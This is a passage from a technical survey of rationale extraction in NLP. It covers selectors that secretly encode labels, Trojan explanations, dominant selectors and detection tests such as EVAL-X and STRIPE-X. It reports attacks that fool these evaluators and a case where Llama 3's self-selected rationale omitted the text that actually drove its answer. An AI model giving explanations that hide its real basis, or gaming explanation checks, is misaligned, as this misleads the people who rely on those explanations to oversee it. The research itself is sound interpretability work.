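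In one example from the SSR paper, the extractor classified a film as bad because it "received a lukewarm response" on review sites. The paper counts this as a shortcut because a viewer may enjoy a film that others disliked. This is debatable, since other people's opinions are some evidence about a film. SSR treats everything that annotators left unmarked as misleading. In the film-review study by Zaidan and colleagues, one annotator marked about twice as many passages as another, so some of SSR's shortcuts are probably real evidence that an annotator skipped.

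Yue and colleagues compared token F1 on the five ERASER tasks. The fourth row shows an extractor that trains on the same human marks but does not use shortcuts, and the fifth shows the first version of SSR without the extra texts.

| System | Needs besides labels | Movies | MultiRC | BoolQ | Evidence Inference | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard extractor | Nothing | 28.1 | 23.9 | 19.7 | 8.9 | 25.4 |
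| INVRAT | Environments | 28.6 | 30.4 | 20.8 | 9.0 | 41.4 |
| MCD | Nothing | 29.1 | 31.1 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 44.6 |
| Human marks only | Marks for 25% of texts | 30.4 | 55.4 | 43.0 | 25.1 | 40.7 |
| SSR | Marks for 25% of texts | 33.2 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 26.8 | 46.6 |

On MultiRC, human marks raised the score by more than 31 points, while the shortcuts added less than one. The pattern was similar on BoolQ and Evidence Inference, but neither helped much on the film reviews. On FEVER, MCD did better than the extractor with human marks, and it beat INVRAT on all five tasks without needing environments.

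Testing a system on a different kind of data is a more direct way to check whether it relies on correlations, because they may not hold there. Yue and colleagues tested systems trained on ordinary viewers' reviews on short reviews by professional critics. The standard extractor's F1 on the task was 85.3 on other viewers' reviews but 45.3 (standard deviation 8.1) on the critics'. With human marks alone, the score on the critics' reviews was 75.9, and with SSR it was 79.4. The second version of SSR, which replaces shortcuts with similar words, raised it to 83.5.

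## When the selector makes the decision itself

A selector can mislead even when the data contains no shortcut, because its choice of words can encode the label. For example, a selector could keep the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one. From the Partridge review, the predictor receives "Dark" and a row of gaps, and it outputs "positive". Any other opening word would produce the same output, since the predictor only has to detect which position holds a word. The system is right whenever the selector classifies the review correctly. The exclusion guarantee still holds, because the predictor received no other word from the review.

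This is called *encoding*. Training can arrive at it through degeneration, in which the predictor learns to read meaningless selections such as hyphens, but encoding doesn't require an unlucky start. The two-position code achieves the lowest prediction loss any rationale could, with the length penalty of a single word.

In such a code, a choice among *n* options can carry log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each have 784 pixels, so the choice of one pixel can carry about 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 needed to name one of ten digits. In a 145-word beer review, the choice of one word can carry 7.2 bits, and a positive or negative rating needs only 1.

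### One feature can be enough

Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training rewards such codes. Their first lemma is about inputs with *D* features (words or pixels, for example) and *K* possible classes. At the optimum, the selector keeps at most one feature per input if the following conditions hold:

- The input determines the label completely, without noise.
- There are at least as many features as classes.
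- The penalty rises with every additional feature.
- The marker for a dropped feature never occurs as a real value, so the predictor can tell which features the mask dropped.

The proof counts masks. One mask keeps nothing, and *D* masks keep exactly one feature, which makes

$$\binom{D}{0} + \binom{D}{1} = 1 + D > K$$

masks in total. The selector can therefore classify the input itself and use a different mask for each class, and the predictor only has to learn which mask belongs to which class. No other solution predicts better, and every solution that keeps more features has a higher penalty. For MNIST, there are 785 such masks for ten digits.

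Real ratings are noisy, so the best prediction is a probability rather than a certain label. A further lemma covers this case, in which the selector needs a different mask for each probability it has to encode. A 145-word review has 146 masks that select at most one word, enough to encode the chance of a positive rating to the nearest per cent. It has 10,586 masks that select at most two words, enough for steps of about 0.01 per cent.

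The lemmas describe the lowest point of the loss, which training may never reach. The extractors that scored an F1 above 70 on beer reviews clearly didn't keep one arbitrary word. But their good rationales may partly depend on imperfect training, so a stronger selector or a better gradient could make the rationales worse. Storek and colleagues found a hint of this in their experiments, where a trainable BERT selector did worse than a fixed one until they added noise.

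A target length doesn't solve the problem either. It rules out one-word rationales, but if a selector must keep 22 of 145 words, its choice of which words to keep could still carry more than 80 bits. Most of the selected words can be real evidence while a few signal the label. Closing the gaps between selected words before the predictor receives the text removes codes based on position, but the selector can still keep "the" for one label and "a" for the other.

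### The feature that decides which others matter

The second lemma concerns evidence that the selector leaves out. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin in the blood indicates injury to the heart, and images of the heart are then the most informative evidence. If the level is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. They call troponin a *control flow* feature because it determines which other features matter.

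A selector can use the troponin level to choose an image and then leave the level out of the rationale. The predictor doesn't need the level, because receiving a heart image implies that troponin was abnormal. Including it would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. The lemma shows that this holds whenever the data follow a tree of such decisions and every branch ends in a different set of features. A doctor would see an X-ray as the reason for the prediction, with no indication that the selector had used a blood test to choose it.

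Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 11 numbers per example, where the sign of the eleventh determines which of the others produce the label. By the lemma, L2X and INVASE, which both train a selector and a new predictor together, should never keep the eleventh number. L2X kept it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and INVASE in 38 to 47 per cent. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete optimization in INVASE and to the fixed number of features in L2X, which lets it include an extra one without penalty.

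The two lemmas require enough features for the classes, or different features in every branch. *Hide&Seek* extends the result to a setting with neither restriction, where the label may depend only on which range a feature falls in, such as below or above zero. L2X and INVASE can still leak information there.

### A predictor that never learned the code

A code is useful only to a predictor that has learned to read it. *EVAL-X*, the test that Jethani and colleagues propose, therefore trains a separate evaluator on random masks. For every training example, a coin toss for each feature determines whether to keep it, and the evaluator learns to predict the label from what remains:

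$$\max_q\ \ \text{average of } \log q(\text{label} \mid \text{random mask} \times \text{input})$$

The coin tosses are independent of the label, so the first word is missing equally often from positive and negative reviews. Given only "Dark", an ideal evaluator outputs the share of reviews beginning with "Dark" that are positive. After training, the evaluator predicts labels from the selector's rationales. If it is much less accurate than the system's own predictor, that predictor was probably relying on a code in the selector's choice of words.

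Training a new model on the selector's own rationales would not work as a test, because the new model could also learn how the selector encodes the label. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) repeats this objection to evaluations that retrain a model, because they can give high scores to methods that encode the label in the locations of the removed features.

REAL-X uses the same idea to train an extractor. Its predictor learns only from random masks, and its selector learns to pick features that help this predictor, with a penalty for each feature it picks. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's masks, it cannot learn to infer the label from which features were selected. Training the predictor to completion first works about as well as training both models at once. Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with BASE-X, which has the same gradient estimator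 and penalty but trains its two models jointly, so its predictor learns from the selector's masks.

In the MNIST experiment, each method used the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5 per cent of the accuracy of a model trained on whole images.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 97.8% | – |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
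| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X kept a single pixel, from which its own predictor identified the right digit 96 per cent of the time. Given the same pixel, the evaluator was about as accurate as always guessing the most common digit. BASE-X signalled some 1s and 7s by keeping a few pixels or none. It differs from REAL-X only in how the predictor is trained, so most of the gap between them must come from joint training, not the optimizer.

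REAL-X also lost 7 points, which is odd because its own predictor and the evaluator learn from the same kind of random masks, and two perfect models trained this way would make the same predictions. The most likely explanation is that the selector learned to exploit errors specific to its own predictor. Random masks don't prevent this, because they only keep the predictor from adapting to the selector.

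The same researchers also trained the four methods to recognize an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. About half the images showed one. Accuracy fell from 75.0 to 54.0 per cent for L2X and from 74.3 to 51.7 per cent for BASE-X when the researchers used EVAL-X to evaluate the selections. Two radiologists then ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected patches gave enough information for a diagnosis. They saw the selections in random order and could rank methods equally. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57).

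The radiologists' near-unanimous preference shows that REAL-X picked medically relevant patches, mostly around the edges of the heart, but it doesn't show that the selector based its choice on those patches alone.

### How well one model can learn every subset

In theory, the best evaluator gives the right probability for every possible subset of the input, but one network has to learn all of these probabilities. With 11 features there are only 2,048 subsets, so Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model on each one for comparison. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

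| First artificial dataset | One evaluator | 2,048 separate models |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 0.774 | 0.798 |
| BASE-X | 0.762 | 0.773 |
| L2X | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| INVASE | 0.740 | 0.767 |

The single evaluator slightly underestimated every method, by at most 0.027. The paper concludes that the trend among the methods stays the same. This is nearly right, but L2X and INVASE swap places. On the other two datasets, the differences were 0.005 or less.

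This check provides little evidence about images or reviews, which have far more possible subsets. A random mask also keeps about half of the input. For MNIST that means 392 pixels, with a standard deviation of 14, so the evaluator practically never trains on an image with one pixel, or even with 200. For a 145-word review, a typical rationale of 14 or 15 words is almost ten standard deviations below the average mask. The evaluator is therefore extrapolating on small selections, where its accuracy matters most. The conclusion about L2X still holds, since no model could reliably identify digits from the brightness of one pixel. But a drop of 5 or 10 points could come from either a code in the selection or a weak evaluator.

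The error can also be in the opposite direction. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) mentions an experiment on retinal images in which small selections scored higher than the full image. A perfect evaluator could not produce this result, because part of an image never contains more information than the whole.

### Trojan explanations

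Jacovi and Goldberg describe the problem from the user's side. They use the term *Trojan explanation* for a rationale that carries information in a way the user would not expect, and give three types:

- The mask alone carries the label, for instance by highlighting the beginning of the text for one class and the end for another.
- An arbitrary feature of the kept text carries it, such as commas for one class and full stops for another, or the number of capital letters.
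- The absence of evidence carries it. If the selector keeps words of praise from positive reviews and neutral words from all others, the predictor can output "negative" by default.

The last type is not always a fault, because a review with no praise may well be negative. But a user who sees "with a" highlighted can't tell that the lack of praise was the reason.

To look for such codes, they trained a small network to predict each extractor's decision from the zeros and ones of its mask alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent. A dash means they could not get the training to work.

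| Extractor | Film sentences (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Product reviews (Elec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2016 design | 59.7 | 41.4 | 69.1 | 60.8 |
| HardKuma | 62.8 | 42.4 | – | – |
| FRESH | 52.2 | 35.4 | 54.2 | 58.4 |

For the 2016 design on IMDB, the mask alone reveals the decision in 69.1 per cent of reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that this shows only that the predictor isn't guaranteed to ignore the mask, not that it uses it. A mask can be informative for innocent reasons, for example if critics put praise and complaints in different parts of a review, or if negative reviews are shorter.

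FRESH gives a rough idea of how much of the 2016 design's figure could arise without a code, because it selects text using the scores of a separately trained classifier and so has no joint training in which a code could develop. On IMDB, FRESH's masks reach only 54.2 per cent, which makes the 2016 design's figure more suspicious. On product reviews, the two designs' figures are nearly equal.

In a second experiment, the rationale's length and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters predicted the decisions better than the same measures from the full text in every testable case, by 0.8 to 6.6 points. The full text is a fairer baseline than chance because it already includes any natural link between punctuation and opinion. Selection strengthened that link only moderately.

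### Deciding on one span and showing another

A Trojan explanation often looks wrong, as the lone hyphen did, but Jacovi and Goldberg describe a second failure that can look reasonable. A *dominant selector* decides from one part of the text, span A, then passes the predictor another part, span B, that will lead it to the same decision. Their example is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short."

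Here "Iran" is span A and "disappointed" is span B. "Iran" predicts negative reviews in the training data more reliably than "disappointed", since many reviewers write that they were not disappointed. The selector has learned to imitate human highlighting, and people avoid marking a country's name as a reason to dislike a film. The selector therefore classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed". If the film were about Hawaii, it would classify the review as positive.

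An example with invented numbers shows why the predictor learns to rely on the selector's hidden decision. Suppose that 60 per cent of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, and that when the selector decides such a review is negative, it is right 90 per cent of the time. If it keeps "disappointed" only after deciding on "negative", then 90 per cent of the rationales with this word come from negative reviews. A predictor trained on these rationales will treat "disappointed" as much stronger evidence of a negative review than it is.

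The example depends on a selector that imitates people, but an extractor trained on labels alone can favor span B for other reasons. Span B may be shorter, which lowers the penalty, or the predictor may already have learned to use it. The second case is the interlocking described earlier, where the selector has found better evidence and leaves it out only because the predictor can't use it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine two systems that classify a long, mixed review of a plastic book holder as positive. One highlights only "nice", while the other highlights a summary of the good and bad points. The word "nice" doesn't show whether sturdiness affected the decision, because the selector must have used the rest of the review to choose that word.

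EVAL-X is badly suited to detecting this. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) tests it with a deliberately uninformative explanation. An ordinary classifier first labels a film review from the full text, with 92.5 per cent accuracy. A simple rule then keeps the words in the review that are most typical of the predicted label in the training data. The rule uses nothing from the classifier except its decision, so the words can't show how the classifier reached that decision.

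| Words kept | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with EVAL-X | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% |

A fall of more than 10 points counts as detection, so the explanation passes when it has ten or more words. The evaluator is right about these words, since a review full of words like "awful" probably is negative. It measures whether the words support the label, and a dominant selector can choose words that do.

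In a second attack, Hsia and colleagues looked for single words, however irrelevant, that made the evaluator output the desired label. They didn't have access to the evaluator, so they trained four imitations and combined their predictions by vote. One word per review was enough for 84.0 per cent accuracy on EVAL-X, compared with 89.0 per cent for the system itself. REAL-X's missing 7 points suggested this weakness. EVAL-X can fail to detect even a simple code if the selector was trained against a similar model.

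### A formal definition of encoding

So far, "encoding" has covered several tricks with no common definition. Puli and colleagues supply one. A selection encodes if the fact that the selector made it adds information about the label that the kept words don't provide:

$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{kept words, and the selector kept exactly these}) \ne P(\text{label} \mid \text{kept words})$$

The right-hand side covers all inputs that have these words in these places, regardless of what the selector kept. In the opening example, reviews that begin with "Dark" may be positive half the time, but those where the selector keeps "Dark" are always positive. The definition requires this inequality to hold for a set of rationales with nonzero probability.

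They show that whenever a selection encodes, something in the text besides the kept words influenced the selection, and that influence is informative about the label. A selector that always keeps the opening sentence can't encode, however poor its rationales are. If a selection doesn't encode, all the predictive information in the rationale is in the words the user can read.

The definition covers position codes, missing control flow features and *prediction-based* encoding, which is close to what a dominant selector does. One example is a review of the form "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The selector uses "not great" to classify the film as bad, then keeps "terrible" because it is more strongly associated with bad reviews, even though it describes the day.

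They also show how EVAL-X can fail. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be three fair coin tosses. If *c* is 1, the label copies *a* with 90 per cent probability, and if *c* is 0, it copies *b* with the same probability. A selector that may keep only one input can use *c* to choose between *a* and *b* while leaving *c* out of its selection. The table compares this selection with two that don't encode. The EVAL-X score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the right label, so higher is better, and guessing scores −0.693. The scores are calculated for a perfect evaluator.

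| What the selector keeps | EVAL-X score | Information added by the selection | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* and the input that it points to | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Always *a* | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| *a* or *b*, depending on the hidden *c* | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.48 |

A selection that shows everything relevant gets the best score. Puli and colleagues prove that this is true in general and call it *weak detection*. When only one input can be selected, however, the encoding selection scores higher than any fixed choice, including *a*. Accuracy doesn't fall either, because the evaluator, given *a* alone, outputs the value of *a* as the label and is right 90 per cent of the time, exactly as often as a predictor that knows the code.

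Tests on the discarded text also fail to detect the encoding. ROAR, which retrains a model after removing the selected features, gives the encoding selection a perfect score because the remaining two inputs contain no information about the label. For the same reason, the complement predictor in the three-player game would do no better than chance, so the selector would not be penalized.

*STRIPE-X* subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

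$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X score} - \alpha \times I(\text{label};\, \text{selection} \mid \text{kept words})$$

The last factor is the mutual information between the label and whether the selector made this selection, given the kept words. It is zero only if the selection encodes nothing. The table uses α = 20, as in all of the paper's experiments. A selection that doesn't encode always scores at least as high as guessing, so a lower score is a sign of encoding.

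Puli and colleagues call this *strong detection*, meaning that every selection without encoding scores above every selection with it. Their theorem proves something slightly weaker. A large enough α exists for any given encoding selection, but the value needed grows without limit as the encoding becomes fainter, so no single α can catch every case. They acknowledge that a large α also penalizes selections without encoding if the mutual information is slightly overestimated.

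They tried the method on images with four patches, two coloured squares and two animal photographs. The colour of one square determines whether the label comes from the upper or the lower photograph. When restricted to one patch, REAL-X always kept the relevant photograph and left out the colour, so its selection was encoding. EVAL-X scored this kind of selection at −0.41, better than the −0.61 for always keeping the photograph in the same position. STRIPE-X scored it at −0.87, below the threshold of −0.69.

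This qualifies the claim by Jethani and colleagues that REAL-X can't predict accurately when its selector omits control flow features. In their own experiments, where the penalty was loose enough to allow these features, REAL-X kept them every time, but it did not when a strict limit forced it to choose between features. Most text extractors have a limit on length.

STRIPE-X also works on rationales from other sources. In 2024 Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a large language model, to classify short reviews in which one adjective describes the reviewer's day and another the film. A second sentence either leaves the adjectives as they are or tells the reader to swap them. The researchers also asked the model to select every word it had relied on. In more than 70 per cent of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the second sentence, which determined which adjective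 applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

The main obstacle to using the method with a normal extractor is training the second network it needs, which predicts from the kept words whether the selector would make that particular selection. This is feasible with four patches, or with the five most common selections in the Llama test. But in reviews of 145 words, almost every selection occurs only once, so the network has hardly anything to learn from.

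### Predicting before selecting

Another remedy is to make the decision before the selector runs. Jacovi and Goldberg propose *predict-select-verify*, in which a predictor first classifies the full text. The selector then looks for a part of the text that leads the same predictor to the same class, and a final step checks that it does. Jacovi and Goldberg use BERT as the predictor and add randomly highlighted texts to its training so that it can also process fragments.

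What a rationale shows depends on whether the model selects or predicts first. In select-then-predict, a selector trained on the labels can make the decision before it selects any text, and the exclusion guarantee can't rule this out. The rationale may therefore omit text that the decision depended on, though users may assume it is complete. In predict-select-verify, the rationale is offered only as evidence for a decision already made, and the check ensures that it supports that decision. Selection also doesn't reduce accuracy, because the predictor has the full text. On IMDB, three select-then-predict systems made 13 to 22 per cent more errors than comparable classifiers without a selector.

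Many fragments can pass the check, so Jacovi and Goldberg look for *contrastive* ones, which explain why the model chose one class and not another. The user picks the other class and a passage that supports it, and the system searches for the smallest addition that turns the prediction back to the original class. In one example, a model misclassified a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, the model predicted "business". Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought back the error. A developer can use this to find the words that cause the mistake, although the brute-force search slows down as the addition grows. A 64-word text already has 41,664 combinations of three words.

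Jacovi and Goldberg state that this scheme makes Trojan explanations and dominant selectors impossible. They are right in the sense that the selector can no longer cause the decision. But the user may face much the same problem, because the hidden decision has moved from the selector to the predictor. If the predictor outputs "negative" for any text without praise, a highlighted "with a" passes the check for every negative review. In the film example, the predictor could classify the full review as negative because of "Iran", and the selector could then highlight "disappointed", which also passes.

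In these systems, the rationale doesn't include all the evidence the predictor considered. They therefore can't guarantee that text outside the rationale had no effect on the prediction, but they can meet the more modest claim they make instead.

### Which remedy removes which failure

| Remedy | Label coded in positions or punctuation | Deciding feature left out | Decision from one span, another shown |
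|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X (a test) | Detects it, unless the selector trained against a similar evaluator | Can miss it when the length limit is strict | Misses it if the shown span also supports the label |
| REAL-X (a training method) | Mostly prevents it | Prevents it only if the limit leaves room | Doesn't prevent it |
| STRIPE-X (a test) | Detects it, if the estimates are good | Detects it, if the estimates are good | Detects some cases |
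| Predict-select-verify (a different order) | The selector can't pass on a decision, but arbitrary words may pass the check | Doesn't require the feature to appear | Moves the hidden decision to the predictor |

The last column is the weakest. REAL-X may even encourage a dominant selector. Its predictor gives "stale" and "lovely" their ordinary meanings, and its selector minimizes the loss by predicting the label from the whole review and then keeping whichever word best supports that label, even when the review also contains evidence for the other one.

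STRIPE-X comes closest to exposing this. If "Iran" predicts the label in the data, the choice of "disappointed" carries extra information and the score falls. But the score doesn't identify "Iran" as the source, and it doesn't fall if the hidden word is unrelated to the label in the test data. A selector could learn a prejudice from one set of reviews and keep applying it to a balanced set, where the selector would count as not encoding.

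One possible solution is to use the model's output as the label, which Puli and colleagues note their definition allows. For an extractor, this makes the requirement extremely strict. Once the selector has kept "disappointed", the output is fixed. To avoid encoding, the system would therefore have to give that same output for practically every review with "disappointed" in that position, even when the selector keeps other words. Almost any selector that adapts to the text would fail, whether or not its rationales are misleading.

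A more direct way to detect a dominant selector is to change a word outside the rationale and run both models again. If replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" turns the prediction positive, the highlighted "disappointed" was not the whole reason. None of the four remedies includes this test. However, testing every unselected word in a 145-word review takes more than 120 extra runs, and changing one word at a time can miss the cause when either of two words would have been enough to produce the prediction.

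## Measuring whether a rationale is faithful and useful

Changing unselected words one by one is slow, so most evaluations delete many words at once. They compare a model's confidence on the full text with its confidence on the rationale alone and on the text without the rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned these comparisons into two scores and published them with seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence.

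### Two scores from deleting text

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted from the full text. The scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{text without rationale})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{rationale alone})$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to a positive appearance rating for the Partridge review, and the rationale is the opening sentence. The probability is 0.4 when the model reads the review without that sentence and 0.8 when it reads only that sentence. Comprehensiveness is then 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so the name "sufficiency" is confusing. Sufficiency can be negative, for instance when the rationale leaves out evidence against the label.

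If a method scores every word's importance instead of selecting some words, DeYoung and colleagues treat the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn as the rationale and average the results.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores depend on the model as well as the rationale. With two labels, a model should output about 0.5 if the text left after removing the rationale contains nothing useful to it. A perfect rationale then has a comprehensiveness of 0.4 if the model's original output was 0.9, but only 0.1 if it was 0.6. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) similarly criticizes the use of sufficiency to rank methods without an agreed standard for what counts as a high or low value. In its experiments, good sufficiency scores also did not predict whether rationales would help a classifier learn.

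Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can contradict each other. The earlier classifier, for example, needs only one of the two words in "lovely, gorgeous". If the rationale is "lovely", the classifier gives the same output on the rationale, on the rest of the text and on the full text, so both scores are zero. Zero is ideal for sufficiency but very poor for comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats such conflicts as a general problem. It adds a third criterion, *infidelity*, which measures how badly a set of word scores predicts the effect of small changes to the input. A claim that a rationale is "faithful" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the criterion used.

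### A predictor that never received the full text

Both formulas start from the model's output on the full text, but a select-then-predict system has no such output. Its predictor was trained only on rationales, which may contain 15 per cent of the words, so training did not determine how it should handle a whole review.

An evaluator could use the system's normal output instead, but the predictor produces that output from the rationale alone. The two terms in the sufficiency formula are then identical, so every rationale, even a single hyphen, gets a perfect score of zero.

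Comprehensiveness can be misleading. Suppose a predictor has learned to treat a hyphen as a signal for "negative" and gives that label a probability of 0.95 when its input contains one. It never learned to interpret the rest of the review, so without the hyphen it outputs 0.5. The hyphen gets a comprehensiveness of 0.45, close to the best a useful rationale could achieve, even though all the real evidence is in the remaining text.

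DeYoung and colleagues avoid the problem by not computing either score for such systems, which they call "inherently faithful", and reporting only their overlap with human marks. But this exempts the systems in which encoding can develop. Their MultiRC results include two versions of the 2016 design, both of which count as inherently faithful. The version trained on labels alone scored 0.648 on the task and 0.000 on overlap, because its training had degenerated. The version trained with human marks scored 0.655 on the task and 0.456 on overlap.

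Ordinary classifiers can also get inflated scores. Hsia and colleagues greatly improved a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing its predictions or its explanations on normal test texts. Whole texts, rationales and leftovers look different, so a model can learn to behave differently on each. For example, a model whose confidence drops whenever it receives leftovers will score very well on comprehensiveness, whatever the rationale contains.

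### Retraining on the altered inputs

The scores assume that confidence falls because evidence has been removed, but it may also fall because a text with gaps looks unfamiliar to the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with the average colour.

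| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on intact images | 76.68% |
| Trained on intact images, tested on altered ones | 0.5% |
| Trained and tested on altered images | 63.53% |

The retrained classifier recovered 63 of the 76 points that the first one lost, so the remaining tenth of the pixels held most of the information. The first classifier's score fell mostly because it was unfamiliar with images that had so many pixels removed.

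Their test, *ROAR* (remove and retrain), works as follows.

1. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. The researchers replace the top-ranked share, from 10 to 90 per cent, with the average colour.
3. They train a new classifier from scratch on the altered images, five times over.
4. They measure how far its accuracy falls. A larger fall means a better ranking.

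Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method matched or did worse than a random ranking. Only two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps clearly beat the random ranking.

ROAR tests a new model, not the one that produced the explanation. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative for the original model too. If it doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been useless, or others may have carried the same information. They also warn that the score is unreliable for models that explicitly ignore some of their inputs, as rationale extractors do. If an extractor keeps only "lovely" from "lovely, gorgeous", ROAR deletes "lovely" and the new classifier learns to use "gorgeous". Accuracy stays the same, so "lovely" appears unimportant even though it was the only word the original predictor received. Hooker and colleagues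 recommend hiding the ignored inputs before retraining, which here would mean deleting "gorgeous" as well.

Retraining also lets the new model learn a selector's code. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels are an additional cue. Under the earlier two-position code (first word for positive reviews, second for negative), the gaps that ROAR leaves reveal the label, so the new classifier stays accurate and the selection looks worthless, which happens to be correct. But if a researcher instead retrains on only the selected words to measure sufficiency, the same code gets a perfect score, a flaw that EVAL-X is meant to avoid.

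*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR scores for images also have a persistent bias related to how blurry the attribution map is.

### What a model could not have learned

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual objection to unfamiliar inputs is too weak. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the fall in confidence, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

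Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and it may not. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words by sentiment, and an explanation measures a word's importance by comparing the model's output for that word with its output for BERT's mask token, a filler symbol. The mask token never occurred in this training, so the output for it depends on the random starting weights and on settings such as the learning rate, not on data. Two training runs might both give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but give the mask token 0.9 in the first run and 0.2 in the second (invented numbers). The importance of "awful" would then be 0.05 in the first run and 0.75 in the second, even though both models learned the same thing about the word.

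The remedy is to train the model on texts with words missing. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text, with the same label, keeping only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with words missing. It also changed the scores, which the table shows in percentage points. They come from a random search that tries up to about 1,000 selections per text and keeps the one with the best score.

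| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, with gapped texts | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, with gapped texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 87.4 | 84.6 | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| BoolQ | 55.8 | 31.6 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.8 | 26.5 | −17.1 | −12.7 |
| FEVER | 32.5 | 18.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| MultiRC | 35.3 | 22.2 | −7.4 | −6.0 |

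Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find a deletion that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme when the texts are unfamiliar. This is probably only part of the reason, because a model trained on fragments also learns to predict from whatever text remains, so deleting the best evidence may really hurt its predictions less.

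The random search also matched or beat well-known methods. It had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, so random trial and error is enough to get a good score. Anyone searching for the best-scoring selection needs to be confident that the score measures the right thing, but the table suggests that for ordinary classifiers it partly measures something else.

### What human marks can't tell

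The usual measure for rationale extractors is overlap with human marks, which can be computed without deleting text or using a second model. Its practical maximum is below 1 because annotators disagree. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority and found an average F1 of 0.62 on BoolQ, 0.80 on film reviews and 0.87 on FEVER.

On the same benchmark, overlap can also favor a different explanation than the deletion scores do. The table compares four ways of ranking the words for one classifier on each dataset. Overlap here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the marked words come first in the ranking.

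| Ranking | Films, overlap | Films, comprehensiveness | MultiRC, overlap | MultiRC, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.244 | 0.036 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.208 | 0.213 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.186 | 0.029 |

Apart from the random ranking, the methods' order by overlap is the exact reverse of their order by comprehensiveness. On MultiRC, attention best matched people's choices, but deleting the words with the most attention affected the classifier hardly more than deleting random words. The deletion scores have their own faults, but unlike overlap, they depend on how the classifier responds to the text.

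Overlap scores therefore penalize a rationale for accurately showing that a model relies on the wrong words. A rationale that truthfully selected "Excellent" as the basis for an appearance rating would score zero, and a developer who picks the version with the highest overlap will pick one that hides this fault.

*Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) explicitly optimizes overlap. Its method starts with a model for *natural language inference*, which predicts whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. The method has three steps for checking claims.

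1. The inference model trains on human marks for 10 per cent of the texts. A marked sentence counts as support if the claim is true and as a contradiction if it is false. Unmarked sentences count as neutral.
2. The trained model judges the sentences in the other texts. Every sentence that it doesn't judge neutral becomes a target for the selector.
3. The selector learns to keep these sentences, and the predictor learns to label the claim from them.

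The table gives F1 for whole sentences, averaged over three runs.

| System | FEVER | MultiRC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck, labels only | 38.9 | 23.1 | 10.3 |
| Entailment signal, 10% of marks | 80.1 | 56.4 | 29.6 |
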